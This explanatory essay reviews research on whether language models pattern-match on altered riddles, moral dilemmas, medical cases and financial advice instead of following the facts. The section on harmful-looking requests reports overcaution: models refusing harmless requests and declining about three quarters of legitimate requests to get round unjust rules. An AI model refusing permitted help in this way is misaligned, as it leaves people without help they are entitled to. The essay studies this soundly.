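The written solutions are harder to explain away. Four people checked eight models' solutions for material wrongly carried over from the original puzzles, and found it in between 34 and 80 of each model's 97 solutions. In one unpuzzle, there are two ducks in front of a chicken, two behind it and one to its left, so there are five ducks. But o1 answered three, which is the answer to the original riddle, and explained that "Chicken" was the nickname of one of the ducks. In another, four people want to cross a river in a boat that can carry 300 kg. Claude 3.5 Sonnet calculated that the people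 and their supplies weighed 290 kg, noted that this was within the limit, and then concluded that they couldn't all cross at once.

### Phantom Recall

In the unpuzzles, the changed fact usually makes the problem easier. Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) changed numbers or conditions in 25 well-known puzzles to make 149 versions, each needing a different answer. The title of their paper, *PHANTOM RECALL*, is their name for a confident answer or explanation that fits the original puzzle but not the changed one.

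Six models from large companies were almost perfect on the original puzzles. Three people judged their answers to the altered versions, and o3 scored highest with 59.7%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro with 58.4%. GPT-4o scored lowest with 29.5%. Five smaller models with published weights scored between 22% and 50%. A prompt that forbade memorised solutions and unstated assumptions raised the smaller models' scores by only 5 to 10 points.

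Part of the shortfall may come from the answer key. In one altered puzzle, a man calls his dog across a river in heavy rain, and the dog crosses without using the bridge or getting "a single fur wet". The answer in the key is that the dog is bald. The altered puzzle therefore still relies on a trick, and a model could fail by reading it too literally. The judges also had instructions to reject any explanation that differed from the key, even a plausible one. The 40% that o3 got wrong therefore can't all count as recall of the original puzzles. The riddle pairs give a cleaner measure because the altered version usually has a plain answer.

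### Does reasoning mode help?

Models that reason at length generally did well in both of these 2025 studies, but most of the comparisons were between different models. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, for example, compare "thinking" with "non-thinking" in OpenAI's models by testing o3 against GPT-4o, which differ in much more than whether they reason before answering. Malek and colleagues tested a closer pair, Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Thinking version. The Thinking version got 36% of the 64 unpuzzles right, against 53% for the ordinary one. It also did worse on the versions with a new setting, so the familiar wording can't fully explain its lower score.

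Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, tested the same models with reasoning mode off and on. They used 80 simplified puzzles based on ten classic ones and asked each question 16 times.

| Model | Right with reasoning mode off | Right with reasoning mode on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73% | 53% |
| Qwen3-32B | 68% | 37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66% | 66% |
| Qwen3-235B | 65% | 38% |

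Reasoning mode made three of the four models much worse and made no difference to the fourth. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning in both settings, so the comparison is between a short written solution and a long one.

The models' solutions often took the changed fact into account at first but still reached the wrong answer. Jang and colleagues used a language model to check whether the opening paragraphs of each solution reflected the stated conditions. For Qwen3-32B, the share that did rose from 84% to 96% when reasoning mode was on, while accuracy fell by almost half. One puzzle altered the famous problem in which breeding rabbits multiply according to the Fibonacci sequence. It made the first pair permanently infertile, so the number of rabbits never changes. A model in reasoning mode rejected this reading as trivial, concluded that the infertility must be temporary, and gave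 the Fibonacci answer.

Shortening the reasoning doesn't always help either. Stopping Qwen3-32B after 2,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) raised its accuracy on altered problems from a mathematics competition from 30% to 51%, but lowered its accuracy on the original problems from 73% to 29%. Longer reasoning helped the model solve hard problems but also led it to wrong answers on easy ones.

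These models are now old, and the gap has narrowed in some newer ones. Across the full sets of riddles and unpuzzles, the smallest gaps between original and altered versions were 13 points for o3, which reasons before answering, and 10 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro without reasoning mode. There seem to be no published results on altered puzzles yet for the leading models of late 2026, so the current gap is unknown.

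Those models are good at real riddles. In *Puzzling-Bench* (2026), a November test of models including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, at least one model solved 72 of 75 puzzles tagged as riddles. This is weak evidence of how they would do on altered versions, since Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did almost equally well on real riddles but very differently on altered ones.

### Is it reasonable to expect a trick?

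Fascendini and colleagues argue that when a question sounds like a riddle, models don't check whether its content calls for a trick. Expecting a trick is reasonable, since most such questions do have one. The researchers consider this objection and reply that the models still skip the check, whether one calls their behavior pattern matching or rational inference from surface features.

The objection is weaker than it first appears, because a rational solver would use all the evidence in the question. Suppose that 95 of every 100 riddle-like questions have a trick. A trick question normally has no satisfactory plain answer, so suppose that a plain answer works for only one of those 95, but for all five of the others. Once the solver sees that a plain answer works, because Monday is the day after Sunday, only six of the 100 questions remain possible. Five of those six have no trick, so it is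 no longer reasonable to expect one.

The reply overstates the opposite case. The models looked for a trick in 83% of real riddles and 50% of altered ones, so the content did affect what they did, though much less than it should have. Whether Gemini 3.1 Pro looked for a trick depended almost entirely on the content.

Models did worse on an altered riddle the better they remembered the original. A general expectation that riddles have tricks also can't explain this result alone, because it should mislead models as often on obscure riddles as on famous ones.

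The objection is stronger against tests that add irrelevant facts. A 2024 experiment added a supposedly irrelevant sentence to school mathematics problems, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.0%. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) describes an attempt to repeat this with GPT-4o and two newer models. Accuracy fell for all three, but many of the added sentences turned out to be relevant. One, for example, made three of a basketball player's baskets worth two points instead of three. GPT-5.5 then screened the problems and kept only the 117 out of 945 whose added sentence was clearly irrelevant. On those, accuracy fell by no more than 2 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

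People rarely mention a fact for no reason, so it was reasonable for the models to try to use it. The screening has a weakness, since a language model may reject the sentences that confuse other language models. Human judges would be a better check. Even so, the result is a warning about any test that scores a model for ignoring something. In an altered riddle, by contrast, the model has to use the changed fact, so a solver who assumes every detail matters will get it right.

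Answering based on the type of question is still pattern matching under the definition used here, even when it is rational. The objection shows that pattern matching can be a good policy, which is presumably why models learn it.

### Could the change be a misprint?

A model that recalls the original well might also treat the altered version as a misquotation, which would explain why better recall led to more errors. Suppose that nine out of ten people who ask how the cowboy could leave on Monday meant to ask the usual riddle. An answer about the horse would then give nine of them what they wanted. But the model could satisfy all ten by answering that Monday is just the next day and adding that in the usual version the cowboy leaves on Sunday, which is the horse's name.

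The riddle experiment discouraged this reply. Its prompt required one definitive answer, and its scoring rules either marked a response with two answers as wrong or excluded it as ambiguous. Letting the model question the riddle's wording would distinguish a model that detects the change but treats it as a likely mistake from one that doesn't detect it.

Some altered puzzles read like mistakes. In a classic problem, three ants at the corners of a triangle each choose a direction at random and walk along the edges. They avoid a collision only if all three go the same way, which happens in two of the eight possible combinations, so the chance of a collision is 1 − 2/8 = 3/4. In the altered version by Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, all the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction", so the chance of a collision is zero. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all answered 3/4.

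One of them explicitly interpreted the phrase as "randomly pick a direction". That is a reasonable correction of an odd sentence, and the user can see it and object. Another treated each ant's choice as a coin toss without mentioning the wording, so the user can't tell whether it reinterpreted the phrase or missed the change. Silently correcting a question does little harm in a riddle, but it could do serious harm when the question is about a patient.

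Other changes are clearly deliberate. Jang and colleagues included the sentence "this is not a Tower of Hanoi problem" in a puzzle that resembled the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of discs between three pegs. A model treated the sentence as a typing error and solved the Tower of Hanoi. Nobody would accidentally write that all 12 coins are counterfeit, as in one of the unpuzzles, when the task in the original is to find the single fake among them.

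Jang and colleagues also told Qwen3-32B that the altered competition problems contained no typing errors and that it must follow the instructions as written. With three versions of this reminder, accuracy rose from 30% to between 36% and 43%, with a margin of error of about 7 points on each figure. If the model had failed mainly because it suspected misprints, the reminder should have helped more. However, the test covered only mathematics problems and one model. Nobody appears to have repeated it with the riddle pairs, where the link between memory and error makes the misprint explanation most plausible.

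## Do moral judgements follow the morally relevant facts?

People disagree about moral questions more than about puzzles, but they often agree about which facts matter. Lying to a spouse is usually wrong, though not when the lie keeps a surprise party secret, and the day of the week makes no difference. A tester can therefore change one fact and say whether a model's judgement should change, even if nobody can settle the original question.

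These examples come from an account in UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of the University of Alabama at Birmingham, of *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers and colleagues, *Nature*, February 2026). Joshua May, a philosopher at the university, wrote the paper with researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities.

### The facsimile problem

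A language model is trained on a great deal of moral argument, including the standard test questions and commentary on them. It can give an acceptable answer by imitating that text, without working out what matters in the case. Haas and colleagues call this the facsimile problem. They count a model that performs well as morally competent only if its answers depend on the morally relevant considerations.

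Asking the model for its reasons doesn't solve the problem, because it can imitate those too. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) proposes challenging each step of a model's argument, on the theory that an imitation should fail under specific questions. But a fluent model may have a reply to every challenge. The philosopher Seth Lazar, who co-wrote several of the studies discussed below, notes in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* that current models easily produce a justification for any side of a question.

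Haas and colleagues recommend new cases in which imitation would lead to the wrong answer. Each case should have both morally relevant and morally irrelevant details that a tester can swap, so that the answers can be evidence for competence as well as against it.

In their example, a man cannot father a child, so his father donates sperm to him and his wife. The man will raise a child who is genetically his half-sibling. The donation resembles incest but lacks the features that make incest wrong. The donor and the wife do not have sex. They are not blood relatives, so the child faces none of the genetic risk of having related parents. If everyone agrees freely, nobody is exploiting a relative. A model that condemns the donation as incest has responded to the resemblance rather than to the morally relevant facts.

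In *Moral evaluations*, a set of slides on a Stanford University website, Moore and Gottlieb present two versions of a similar case. In both, the husband is infertile and does not know it. In one version, his father insists on having sex with the wife and asks her to hide it from her husband. In the other, the father donates sperm through a licensed clinic, with everyone's consent and full disclosure. The two versions clearly deserve different judgements, but the sex, the secrecy and the clinic all change at once, so a model might judge both correctly just by reacting to the reassuring mention of a licence.

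A stricter test would start from the open donation and change one detail at a time. The judgement should change if the wife and the donor hide the donor's identity from the husband, or if the donor threatens to cut off the couple's income unless they accept. It should not change if the donor is a retired plumber or the appointment falls on a Tuesday.

A model can object to the donation and still pass, as long as its objection follows from the facts. It might raise concerns about what the child will be told, or about the donor's place in the family. It fails if its objection relies on something that isn't in the case, such as a blood tie between the donor and the wife. The original example is probably less useful now that it has appeared in *Nature*, since newer models may have learned the intended answer, but the versions that change one detail would still be informative.

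### Finding what matters in a story

A model has to notice the relevant facts before it can weigh them. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) argued in *Discerning What Matters* that most moral tests remove the need to notice them. The test writers leave out irrelevant details, use loaded words such as "steal", and end with an explicit dilemma.

Two experiments tested how much this helps. The first used 12 published stories of the usual kind. The second used 12 stories from an unpublished collection, with the loaded language removed and the relevant facts placed among irrelevant ones. Six models and a group of non-experts listed the morally relevant features of each story, weighted them, gave reasons, reached a conclusion and said what else they would want to know. The second experiment added professional philosophers. Nearly 600 people in each experiment then compared pairs of answers and chose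 the better one on each of the five tasks.

From these choices, Kilov and colleagues calculated a score β for each model, with the non-experts fixed at 0. The chance that a model's answer beats the non-expert one is then

1 ÷ (1 + e^−β).

For example, GPT-4o's β of 0.33 in the first experiment corresponds to winning 58% of the time. The table converts the scores for identifying relevant features in the same way and omits those that did not differ significantly from the non-experts' scores.

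| Who answered | Wins against non-experts, published stories | Wins against non-experts, new stories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | no clear difference |
| o1 | 56% | no clear difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | no clear difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | no clear difference | no clear difference |
| Philosophers | not tested | no clear difference |

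Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash also did worse than the non-experts at weighting the features of the new stories. No model did significantly worse at giving reasons or reaching a conclusion, so the models seem to have difficulty noticing which features matter and judging how much they matter. The philosophers did no better than the non-experts on any task.

Even the weakest model still won about two comparisons in five in the second experiment, though Kilov and colleagues describe the change from the first as a striking reversal. The method also favoured people, because the researchers selected the best of several human answers to each story but used each model's first answer. Since the two experiments used entirely different stories, the decline could come from the irrelevant details, the missing loaded words or the unfamiliar plots. Separating these causes would require testing models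 on two versions of the same story.

A larger study from the same group, *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Guyot and colleagues, 2026), does use two versions. The researchers generated 1,000 moral cases and asked eight models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, to list the relevant features of each. They then repeated the cases with distractions, such as irrelevant details, a short emotional story before the case, or an unrelated earlier conversation.

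They compared the lists with a program that turns text into a string of numbers representing its meaning and measures how closely two strings align, with 1 as the maximum. The lists for the plain and distracting versions of a case averaged between 0.80 and 0.86, depending on the model, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for lists from unrelated cases. The distractions often changed how many features a model listed, but apparently not what the features were about. Scores for a much smaller model, included as a check, fell to the level of unrelated cases under several of the distractions.

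This result favours the models more than the 2025 result did, but the study changed only morally irrelevant details. Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that a model could look stable by producing template-like lists. Their comparison with unrelated cases rules out a model that gives the same list every time, since its lists for unrelated cases would match just as well. But a model could still pass by pattern matching if it recognised a betrayal at work and listed what usually matters in such cases. To detect this, a tester would have to change a morally relevant fact within the same kind of case, for example by having the colleague agree in advance to the supposed betrayal, and check that the list changes.

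### Are the tests too harsh?

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that some of the pessimism about models comes from how researchers score them. They re-examined MoReBench, a collection of dilemmas for which philosophers wrote lists of points that a good analysis should cover. Leading models had covered only about 60–75% of those points.

Zhu and Lazar instead asked the models to do what the philosophers had done and list the points. On a sample of 100 dilemmas, lists by Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 included 84–89% of the philosophers' points, compared with 68–72% for the same models' ordinary answers. An answer can omit a consideration that the model would have named if asked for a full list. They also found that 44% of the philosophers' points were more specific than MoReBench's instructions allowed. After they had language models rewrite these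 points, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9% to 89.3%.

Kilov and colleagues, in their 2025 study, think that existing tests overstate what models can do, because whoever writes a tidy dilemma has already picked out the relevant facts. Zhu and Lazar think that the way existing tests are scored understates what models can do. Both could be right, since MoReBench's dilemmas are tidy and models did well on tidy stories in the 2025 study too. Zhu and Lazar accept that a model could write good lists and still fail in messier situations, and that their results do not show whether it judges for the right reasons.

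Small models can also score highly. Llama 3.2 3B, which is small enough to run on a phone, captured 81% of the philosophers' points when it wrote lists, compared with 54% in its ordinary answers. After the rewriting, Qwen 3.5 9B scored 89.5%, almost the same as GPT-5.4. Even small models may be morally perceptive, but a list of general considerations could also match most of the points whatever the dilemma is. For example, one of the points is whether the response names the stakeholders affected, which is useful in almost any decision.

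Scoring a model's list for one dilemma against the philosophers' points for another would show how much of the 89% comes from general advice. This check is more important because the points were rewritten to be more general. That may make them fairer to an answer that takes a different line of argument, but it also makes them easier to satisfy without considering the details of the case.

### Wording, format and fables

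A model can also list the right facts and then decide on some other basis. Zhu and Lazar cite an experiment by Shaw and colleagues in which unrelated emotional text shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in cases with little ambiguity. Kilov and colleagues used the same emotional texts in their 2026 study and found that the models' lists of relevant features hardly changed. The studies measured different things, so both results could hold. If they do, a stable list of features is poor evidence of a stable judgement.

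Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier claims about models' moral preferences did not hold, because the way researchers presented the options had influenced the results. Haas and colleagues point to another case in which models sometimes gave opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple-choice or asked for a short written reply.

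*MORABLES* (Marcuzzo, Zangari and colleagues, 2025) tested something similar with 709 fables and short stories. In one, a crane removes a bone from a wolf's throat and asks for the promised reward. The wolf calls the crane ungrateful and says that getting its head out unharmed is reward enough. The model has to choose the moral from five options, and the right one is to expect no reward for serving the wicked. One wrong option warns against "ungrateful dissension", which shares a word with the story but has nothing to do with what happens in it.

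The researchers also altered the fables by swapping the animals, adding misleading character traits or inserting empty sentences such as "A fact is a fact." When they changed the form of the question, for instance by asking whether each moral was true or false, the best models contradicted their own answers in roughly 20% of cases. This inconsistency persisted in models that reason before answering.

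Some of these contradictions may not be mistakes. A reader can pick the best of five options and still deny that it is the moral of the story. Some fables are also ambiguous, and the researchers had to replace at least one option in 152 of them after people tried the questions. The 20% is therefore better treated as an upper limit on incoherence, and the models tested are now old. Finding the moral of a fable is closer to reading comprehension than to judging an act, so a model could do it well and still judge real conduct badly.

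### Requests that look harmful

A refusal is also a moral judgement that the model should not help. Companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and a harmless request can look like a dangerous one. The owner of a small shop might ask about common shoplifting methods to watch for them. A model that refuses because the question mentions shoplifting has ignored the owner's purpose, which makes the request legitimate.

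*Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) describes two tests of needless refusal. XSTest has 250 safe questions that share words with unsafe ones, and OR-Bench has 80,000 that seem toxic but are not. Across 32 models in the OR-Bench study, the rankings by safety and by needless refusal had a correlation of 0.89, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Much of the difference between models was therefore in how readily they refused rather than how well they told harmful requests from harmless ones.

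Pattison and colleagues studied requests to break rules that do not deserve obedience. A tenant might want to get around a housing policy that discriminates against families, or a journalist might want to evade an authoritarian government's censors. The researchers used a language model to generate 1,290 cases, including controls in which the rule was fair and the model should refuse. They screened out cases in which a reasonable person could defend the rule, then tested 18 model versions from seven families.

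The models gave usable help in 24.6% of the cases with a bad rule and 4.2% of the controls, so the facts about the rule made some difference. But the models still declined about three quarters of the requests they should have helped with. Danger explains only part of this, because the models still declined 59.6% of the time when Pattison and colleagues excluded every case in which helping might require hazardous knowledge. GPT-5.4 did no better in reasoning mode, helping in 9.7% of cases compared with 9.9% without it.

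In more than half of their refusals, the models discussed whether the rule deserved to be obeyed. Human reviewers thought the automated grader credited models with this discussion too often, so the true share is probably lower. Even so, many models apparently noticed the relevant fact and did not act on it, much like the model that read that the rabbits were infertile and still gave the Fibonacci answer. Lazar suspects that training causes this, particularly OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave.

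A model can refuse less often without getting better at telling bad rules from fair ones. Grok-4 helped in 58.0% of the cases with a bad rule, the highest rate in the study, but also in 33.5% of the controls, where the rule was fair. Pattison and colleagues call it more permissive, not more discriminating. The difference between its two rates, 24.5 percentage points, is slightly above the average of about 20. But Grok-4 was only 1.7 times as likely to help against a bad rule as against a fair one, while the models overall were almost six times as likely. Gemini and Claude models did best, though none combined frequent help against bad rules with rare help against fair ones.

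The three-quarters figure includes some defensible responses. Pattison and colleagues counted a response as declining if it offered sympathy or suggested a legal route but didn't tell the user how to break the rule. For someone facing an unfair workplace policy, the legal route may be good advice. A model also cannot check a user's story, and some people will invent an injustice to get help. That is a good reason to be cautious when a lie could lead to serious harm, but a weak one in the cases that required no hazardous knowledge.

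The controls were separate cases, so they differed from the others in more than the fairness of the rule. A matched pair would keep the request the same. Suppose a tenant asks how to stop the landlord finding out that a child has moved in. In one version, the building bans children. In the other, the landlord bans sleeping in the child's room because it has no fire exit. A model that refuses both requests has responded to the concealment, and one that helps with both has responded to the tenant's distress or helps with everything.

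### People are inconsistent too

Human moral judgement also depends on wording. In a 1981 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. When one programme was described as certain to save 200 people, 72% chose it. In a different group, which read that 400 people would die under the same programme, only 22% chose it. The gap implies that many people would have chosen differently if they had read the other description. One such reversal therefore can't prove that a model has no moral competence unless it also proves that these people have none.

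The comparison makes some reversals excusable. In a real dilemma, a model may be almost evenly divided between two answers, so a trivial change in wording can reverse its answer without much change in how it weighs the facts. A reversal in a clear case is harder to excuse, so the result of Shaw and colleagues is more worrying than an inconsistent answer about a hard choice. A fair comparison would also give people the same pairs of questions, because a 20% contradiction rate is hard to interpret without the human rate.

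A judgement that changes with the wording alone doesn't follow the facts, even though people are inconsistent too. The two groups in the disease experiment had the same facts, so their choices differed because of the description. Lazar adds that institutions and other people hold human judgement in check, and sees no reason to make human limits the standard for machines. A patient who doubts one doctor's judgement can ask another, who may make different mistakes. Millions of people who consult the same model may all get the same mistake, and asking it again in another conversation provides little independent check.

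## Do decisions about patients and clients follow the facts or the type of person?

Advice should change when a relevant fact about a person changes and stay the same when an irrelevant one does. If a patient who wants an acne treatment turns out to be pregnant, a doctor should rule out isotretinoin, which can harm the fetus. If the patient's name is Fatima instead of Emma, the advice should not change. A model that recommended isotretinoin to every acne patient would treat Emma and Fatima alike but still endanger the pregnant patient.

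A fact can matter for one decision and not another, so the tester has to determine which facts are relevant to each decision separately. For example, a client's age affects how long their savings must last, but not whether a fund's fees are too high.

### BBQ and the option of not knowing

BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (Parrish et al., 2022), is an early test of this kind for social stereotypes. In one item, a grandfather and his grandson are trying to book a cab on a phone, and the question is which of them was not comfortable using it. The ambiguous version doesn't include enough information to tell, so the right answer is that it can't be determined. A second version adds a sentence that gives the answer, which sometimes goes against the stereotype.

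Models of the time often chose the stereotype when the facts were missing. They did better when the facts settled the answer, but were still up to 3.4 percentage points more accurate when the right answer fitted the stereotype than when it contradicted it.

Newer models mostly avoid the stereotype. In results that AI companies published in 2025, leading models answered nearly all the ambiguous questions correctly and made more of their mistakes on questions where the facts settle the answer. A model that had learned to answer "unknown" whenever a question contrasts two social groups would be expected to show the same pattern. The questions have also been public since 2022, so training on them may have raised the scores.

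### Medical questions with the right answer removed

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, changed the answer options but not the patient descriptions. They took 100 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a standard set of medical exam questions, and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice in 68 of the questions. Six models answered both versions of those 68, with instructions to reason step by step.

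| Model | Right on the original 68 | Right on the altered 68 | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 | 57 | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 65 | 54 | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60 | 42 | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 63 | 40 | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55 | 29 | 38.2 |

These figures come from the article's table. The article's text and table differ on which models had the three middle drops, so the order of Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o is uncertain. The two models with the smallest drops are the two that reason at length before answering.

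Bedi and colleagues argue that the change shouldn't affect a model that reasons, because the clinical problem is the same. A doctor who thinks a patient needs only reassurance, and doesn't see reassurance on the list, should pick the last option. But a model might avoid that option because it habitually looks for the best of the specific choices, which is a fault in exam technique more than in medicine. The study also doesn't control for the opposite habit, for example with questions where the phrase replaces a wrong option and the right one stays on the list.

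### The habitual diagnosis

*Limitations of Large Language Models in Clinical Problem-Solving Arising from Inflexible Reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) presents 100 questions in which a familiar clue suggests a routine response that another fact makes pointless. Psychologists call fixation on a habitual solution the Einstellung effect. In one question, a patient takes two drugs that promote bleeding and seems lethargic, which would normally raise concern about a brain haemorrhage, but the patient has an invented condition called "Nobrain syndrome" and has no brain. The right answer is to find out more about the patient's history. GPT-4o instead recommended reversing the blood thinner and mentioned a possible haemorrhage.

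The best models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and o1, got 50% and 48% right, while five physicians averaged 66%. Kim and colleagues also asked each question 15 times and varied the patient's age by up to ten days, which should make no difference. The models' answers agreed across repeats much more often than they were right, so the models largely ignored the irrelevant change but often missed the relevant facts.

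A year later, several newer models had caught up. Shidara, Prem and colleagues (2026), in *Advances in LLM Reasoning Enable Flexibility in Clinical Problem-Solving*, gave them the same set of questions, and Claude Opus 4.1 did best with 75%. This isn't clear evidence that the model is better than the physicians, because there were only five of them and their average could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 75%.

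Shidara and colleagues also looked at the 20 questions that most of the physicians got wrong. Claude Opus 4.1 was reliably right on 55% of them and reliably wrong on 25%, while the physicians averaged 36% correct. This comparison favors the model, because selecting questions that most of the physicians missed guarantees the physicians a low score. The questions had also been online since early 2025, so some of the newer models may have seen them in training.

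The expected answer to at least one question is doubtful. In that question, a four-year-old with broken legs has very low blood pressure, measured on an arm that surgeons amputated below the elbow a month earlier. Kim and colleagues treat the reading as untrustworthy. But a cuff normally goes on the upper arm, which this amputation leaves in place, so the reading may be genuine and the child in serious danger. The model's answer was to measure again on the forehead, which is wrong whether or not the reading is genuine.

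### Matched patients

None of these questions has a matched version in which the habitual response is right. *MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) includes such a version for each of its 5,383 cases, which cover 49 diseases. In each original case, two diagnoses were almost equally probable. A language model replaced the findings that pointed to the first diagnosis with findings that pointed to the second, and kept the rest of the patient's story. Four physicians checked 1,500 of the pairs and judged 96% of them sound.

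The first column of figures below gives the share of original cases each model diagnosed correctly. The other columns show what each model did with the altered versions of those cases.

| Model | Original right | Changed to the new diagnosis | Kept the old diagnosis | Gave a third diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54% | 29% | 52% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54% | 20% | 61% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42% | 29% | 43% | 28% |

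Chen and colleagues rank models by how rarely they kept the old diagnosis, which puts Claude Sonnet 4.5 ahead of GPT-5. But the two models switched to the right diagnosis equally often, and Claude ranks higher only because it switched to a wrong one more often.

The low scores on the original cases probably reflect how close the competing diagnoses were. A general lack of medical knowledge doesn't explain these results, because GPT-5 correctly answered 96.3% of the questions on Japan's national medical examination in *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were also on the three-model panel that screened the pairs. The panel kept a pair only if two of the three models agreed that the altered case pointed to the new diagnosis, so GPT-5 presumably accepted many diagnoses that it later failed to reach unaided. Chen and colleagues found that it completely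 overlooked the decisive symptoms in more than a third of its errors.

Soffer, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls of large language models in medical ethics reasoning*, altered some well-known medical ethics cases, much as other researchers altered riddles. In one, parents refuse a blood transfusion for their child on religious grounds. They changed the case to state that the parents had agreed, but many models still recommended overriding the parents' refusal.

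Another puzzle began as a test of sexism. A surgeon cannot operate on an injured boy because "he's my son", although the boy's father is not the surgeon. The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. When Soffer and colleagues changed the puzzle to state that the father was the surgeon, some models still answered that it was the mother. That answer sounds free of gender stereotypes, but the models gave it because it fits the usual version of the puzzle.

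### Financial advice by rule of thumb

In *AI Financial Advice* (2026), Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues asked 1,000 American adults to write requests for advice on spending and investing. They passed usable requests to GPT-5.2 and simulated the lives of people who followed its advice every year from age 22. Some of the advice followed the facts. When a request mentioned financial hardship, for instance, GPT-5.2 recommended a savings rate about 10 percentage points lower.

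Other advice looked more like a rule of thumb. More than 98% of the retirement withdrawals GPT-5.2 recommended were at or below 4% of the client's savings, in line with a popular rule for making money last. Nobody in the simulation lives past 90, so an 85-year-old with no plans to leave an inheritance could spend far more. After a job loss, the model's advice implied cutting spending by about half, matching the drop in income, even for clients with ample savings.

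Missing information explains little of this. When the researchers added the client's age, income, savings and other circumstances to every request and asked directly for figures, 92% of withdrawals were still 4% or less. The response to losing a job hardly changed. A more structured prompt, which also told the model to act as a professional trained in planning over a lifetime, reduced both problems. GPT-5.2 could therefore use the facts better than it did when ordinary people asked.

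### Advice that differs between groups

Mahajan (2026), in *The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset*, used 31,734 answers from GPT-4o, an older model, to test whether irrelevant details about a client change the answer. The request was always the same, but the invented client's gender, caste, education and other details varied. GPT-4o also estimated the client's finances before and after following its advice. When the profile didn't name a district, its estimates of total starting finances were 60.1% higher for men than for otherwise identical women. The gap was 2.5% when the profile named one.

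Mahajan concludes that GPT-4o relies on gender more when it isn't told where a client lives. The comparison can't establish this, because the clients whose district was given were all 25 years old, while the others ranged from 18 to 70. Without a district, GPT-4o's assumed starting wealth averaged about 14,000 rupees at age 25 and 699,000 at 70, so older clients dominate the 60.1%. Among 25-year-olds, the median man and the median woman started with the same resources even without a district. A fair comparison would present the same 25-year-olds with and without a district.

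A gap between men and women remained among the clients with a district. GPT-4o put men's monthly income 7.5% higher than women's before the advice and 19.4% higher afterwards. It more often steered men towards investing and professional networks, and women towards home-based work and community savings groups.

Some of the differences may be good advice. GPT-4o mentioned government schemes to 34% of clients in the General category, but to 71% of those from Scheduled Castes and 74% of those from Scheduled Tribes, the legal categories for historically disadvantaged groups. Some Indian schemes are reserved for these groups, so caste can be relevant to which schemes a client should hear about. But if a client had stated how much money they have, caste would be irrelevant to estimating it.

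### What produces the gap

Even a gap that no rule of eligibility explains need not come from stereotyping. Suppose an adviser pays no attention to gender and recommends 70% in shares to anyone who asks about growth and 50% to anyone who asks about safety. If 60% of men and 40% of women ask about growth, the average recommendations are

men: 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 50% = 62%

women: 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 50% = 58%.

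The four-point gap comes entirely from what the clients asked. Suppose instead that a man and a woman send the same request and neither states an income. An adviser who guesses that the woman earns less, because women do on average, may tell her to keep more in cash. The adviser is using gender to fill in a missing fact, so the difference in advice should disappear once both clients state the same income.

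Guessing that a client earns less because she is a woman is pattern matching. Even if the guess is right on average, it misleads a woman who earns more than most men. The model could instead ask for her income or explain how its advice depends on it.

Choukhmane and colleagues separated the wording of requests from the response to gender. They took the 83% of requests that didn't reveal the writer's gender and added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" at random, so that men's and women's requests each appeared with both labels. They then estimated

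change in share of savings in diversified equity funds = β_D × (a woman wrote the request) + β_S × (the label is "woman") + adjustments for age, income and employment.

The estimates were −0.96 percentage points for β_D and −0.54 for β_S. About two thirds of the combined 1.5-point gap came from what people wrote, and one third from the label. Men wrote more about stocks and investment strategies, and women more about debt and safe deposits. Labels for race had no clear effect, though Choukhmane and colleagues caution that a model's safeguards would detect a statement such as "I am Black" but might miss a name or dialect that suggests race.

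Random variation between answers can also look like a response to the label. When the researchers sent GPT-5.2 the same request five times, the recommended share in equities typically had a standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points, about 12 times the effect of the label. With that much variation, a tester would need roughly 1,100 answers under each label before a gap of 0.54 points exceeded the usual margin of error. The India audit has no baseline from repeated identical requests. When no district was given, a language model acting as judge found bias in about 96% of the audit's pairs of answers to men and women, but two answers to the same man might also have differed in ways that looked biased.

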